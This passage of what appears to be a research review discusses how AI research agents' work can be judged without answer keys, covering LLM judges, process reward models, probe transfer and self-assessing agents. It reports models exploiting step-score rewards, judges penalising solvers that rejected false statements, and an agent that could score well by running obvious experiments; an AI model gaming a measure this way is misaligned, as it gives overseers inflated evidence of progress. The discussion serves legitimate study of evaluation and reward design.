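A chain of valid steps can also lead nowhere useful. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function. The proof is 17 million lines of code for the checker Lean. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slogp".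 Those who wanted to understand why the theorem is true still have no explanation. Lean confirms that every step is valid, but it would also confirm 17 million valid lines leading to a theorem that nobody cared about. This theorem matters because mathematicians had chosen the question long before.

### A research agent at a fork

Suppose an agent is testing a new training method and gives it a 30% chance of working. If the method works, each experiment shows a gain 75% of the time. If it doesn't, luck produces an apparent gain 25% of the time. The first experiments show no gain. Finishing the project would take five more days, and the agent must either commit to all five or switch to its next-best project. It should continue only if

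chance that the method works × value of success > 5 days

where the value of success is measured in days of work on the other project.

| Experiments without a gain | Chance that the method works | Continue only if success is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 17 days |
| 1 | 12.5% | 40 days |
| 2 | 4.5% | 110 days |
| 3 | 1.6% | 320 days |

A checker can verify the middle column from the experiments and the starting assumptions. The decision also depends on the value of success, which no experiment measures. An agent that sees the method as a minor improvement, worth 20 days, should switch after one failure. An agent that thinks it would open up a new field, worth 200 days, should switch only after three. Both can run careful experiments, update their beliefs correctly and report accurately, so a step checker would approve all of their work even though they make opposite choices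 after the first failure.

The agent could write down a stopping rule in advance, and a checker could then verify that the agent followed it. The rule would make it harder to rationalize a failing project, but choosing how many failures to allow still requires knowing what the idea is worth. A checker could object to some decisions to abandon an idea without knowing its worth, because the tests behind them were poor. For example, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied dropped hypotheses after tests on tiny or hand-picked datasets.

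Judges can also discourage an agent from rejecting a bad question. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how models grade university-level proofs, includes problems whose statements are false. Some solvers noticed the error and refused to prove the statement. As judges, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview gave such answers 0.75 and 0.9 out of 1, taking off marks for departing from the instructions. On an algebra problem, model judges accepted "proofs" of a false statement, though human graders had given those proofs zero. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens. But a research agent trained on such grades would learn that answering a bad question is safer than rejecting it.

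### When a new method looks like a mistake

A judge learns what good steps look like from existing solutions, and a better method may look different. In 2026 an amateur used a language model to solve a problem by Paul Erdős that mathematicians had failed to solve for 60 years. People had always started from Erdős's framing of the problem in probability theory. The mathematician Terence Tao said in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that they had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". The model took another route, which led to a correct proof in less than a page, according to Physics World.

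The human attempts all began with the usual first move, so a step scorer trained on them might well have scored the better one lower. Nobody seems to have tested this. The unusual start didn't count against the proof here because the proof was short enough for mathematicians to check as a whole. In a field without proofs, an agent may have to keep building on a promising first step despite months of low scores.

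Grading experiments show that expectations can strongly affect a judge. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five models graded physics answers against reference solutions that the researchers had deliberately made slightly wrong. On five of the questions, all five models gave zero to answers that had earned full marks from a human. The answers used standard physics, so the models were deferring to the reference solution rather than penalizing new methods, but a new method would face the same kind of comparison. Judges may also favor text they find easy to predict. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites a finding by Wataoka and colleagues that models' apparent preference for their own writing is a preference for predictable text, whoever wrote it. If the same holds for reasoning steps, judges would give original reasoning lower scores.

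Mistakes can also go unnoticed because they look familiar. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that step scorers often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. One cause is that correct steps can outnumber incorrect ones in the training data, because even a failed solution usually begins with several good steps.

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) instead scores solutions to research-level mathematics problems by their consequences. A sound method should, for example, also help solve related problems whose answers are known. When two Qwen3 models judged solutions by reading them, 53% of the wrong ones scored above the judge's average for the same question. With the consequence-based method, 8% to 14% of wrong solutions did. An agent could judge a strange new idea by the same principle if there are related problems with known answers.

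### Judges trained on other tasks

If open-ended tasks can't supply labels, a judge could learn from tasks that can and apply what it learned to the open-ended ones. The evidence that this works is mixed, even among tasks with known answers. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared scorers of whole solutions with scorers of individual steps. Among scorers that only output a number, the step scorers did better in mathematics, as Lightman and colleagues had found, but the two kinds were about equal across 14 subjects, including law and health. The most reliable scorer overall wrote out a check of the whole solution before giving a single verdict.

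Length was part of the problem because each additional step gives a scorer another chance to raise a false alarm. A scorer that wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps will raise at least one false alarm in 18% of sound ten-step solutions and 64% of sound fifty-step ones. Step scorers also misjudged solutions that recovered from a mistake, because they were trained to treat everything after the first mistake as wrong. In the mathematics data, 15.3% of solutions contained a wrong step but still reached the right answer, and the step scorers did particularly poorly on these. Research is usually long and full of false starts, so both problems apply to it. Lee and colleagues also blame noisy step labels, which came from another language model because expert labels in fields such as law cost too much.

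Other attempts to apply step judgements learned in one subject to another have had limited success. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* reports that a scorer trained on symbolic logic gave only a weak signal on mathematics, though it improved with more training data. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes many designs for rewarding steps, none of which worked. Even the plausible designs were specific to a task, with different signals for linear algebra and logical inference.

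Probes transfer unevenly too:

- In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on one set of questions had AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.66 on three others. Training on several sets together helped a great deal. For the model Mistral-7B it added 0.42 on science questions and 0.33 on commonsense ones.
- *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) used probes to predict the result of a model's check on its own answer. A probe trained on whether one sentence follows from another reached 0.93 on trivia, but a probe trained on trivia reached only 0.59 in the other direction.
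- *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) moved probes between 25 reasoning tasks. In both models tested, they beat chance in 587 of 600 pairings, but between different types of reasoning the average AUROC was only 0.65 for one model and 0.62 for the other.

How well a probe transfers depends on the model as well as the task. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe on a Llama model kept 81% of its advantage over a simple guess when applied to new questions, while probes on Gemma and Qwen models lost all of theirs. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found fairly robust transfer between two programming benchmarks, which are much more alike. By contrast, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks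 relied on largely different features, and that combining several probes did not make them reliable on new tasks.

A common signal of success probably exists, but it is weak and mixed with signals specific to each task. The researchers could measure how well it transferred only because every test had an answer key. On an open-ended task nobody can calculate the AUROC, so a probe that had stopped working would keep producing confident scores with no sign that it had failed.

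### Rewarding steps that look good

A model trained on any process measure may learn to satisfy the measure without reasoning any better, and it may even reason worse. Training on a step scorer or a probe carries the same risk. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model may "learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable".

A system can game a measure of process just as it can game a measure of results, which weakens Stuhlmüller and Byun's second argument. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that models exploited step scores in training, and that adding a reward for verifiably correct answers helped. An open-ended task has no such answers to reward. As a precaution, developers can keep some process checks out of training and use them only to monitor the agent, so that training doesn't directly push the agent to satisfy them.

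### Agents that learn how to assess themselves

All of these methods rely on people to design the judge. Liu and van der Schaar object to fixed procedures for learning for the same reason that they object to fixed measures of success. An agent may, for instance, become better at producing solutions than at evaluating them, and a loop that relies on its own evaluations then stops helping. They want agents to have "intrinsic metacognitive learning", the ability to evaluate and change how they learn. It has three parts:

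- Knowledge of the agent's own abilities, the demands of a task and the available ways to learn.
- Planning what to learn and how.
- Evaluation of whether the plan worked, which then feeds into the next plan.

Learning counts as intrinsic if the agent decides what to learn and how as it goes along, even if people built it and told it to reflect. An example is an athlete who takes up a new sport, works out which skills are missing, plans the training, and calls in a coach when practising alone stops helping.

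Existing systems do this only in part. STaR, a 2022 method, trains a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning reaches the right answer, but people set every part of the loop. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, keeps track of its skills and chooses its next task. It learned more than a version that followed an expert-designed curriculum, but it never changes its method of learning. Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that such cases are only preliminary evidence. Original research often lacks the clear feedback that Voyager gets in Minecraft, such as whether it has crafted a tool.

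An agent that learns to assess itself needs some signal of whether its assessments are getting better. Liu and van der Schaar suggest several. People could label good and bad decisions about what to learn. The agent could compare how much it learned from different strategies, or developers could run many agents in parallel and keep those that improve most. Tests written by a model, or a model's estimates of reward, could replace missing results. But comparing strategies or agents requires a measure of improvement, so the problem of missing results comes up again when judging the agent's self-assessment. They also warn that an agent left entirely alone might get stuck in unproductive loops, and they favor dividing the work between people and the agent, for example by having people set the goals while the agent manages its own learning.

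An agent could also rely on its existing judgement. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a scorer for reasoning steps without step labels or known answers, using only a language model's word probabilities. When choosing among eight solutions, the scorer was competitive with various scorers trained on human labels. This method makes good use of the model's existing knowledge, but if the model consistently rates a bad kind of argument as good, the scorer will probably learn the same mistake.

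Practising on checkable tasks doesn't solve the problem either. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training with a reward model on open-ended chat improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics with a verifier. But gains on open-ended tasks leveled off under a verifier, and further gains required a reward model. It is still unclear what that reward model should learn from.

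A research agent can test its judgment often, even without agreement about the value of the final result, by predicting the outcome of each experiment before running it. Over hundreds of experiments, it could learn when its confidence is justified and which kinds of argument tend to mislead it. For the research agent at the fork, this record would improve the estimates in the middle column of the table, the chance that the method works. It would not help the agent estimate the value of success, and an agent rewarded only for accurate predictions could score well by running experiments with obvious results.
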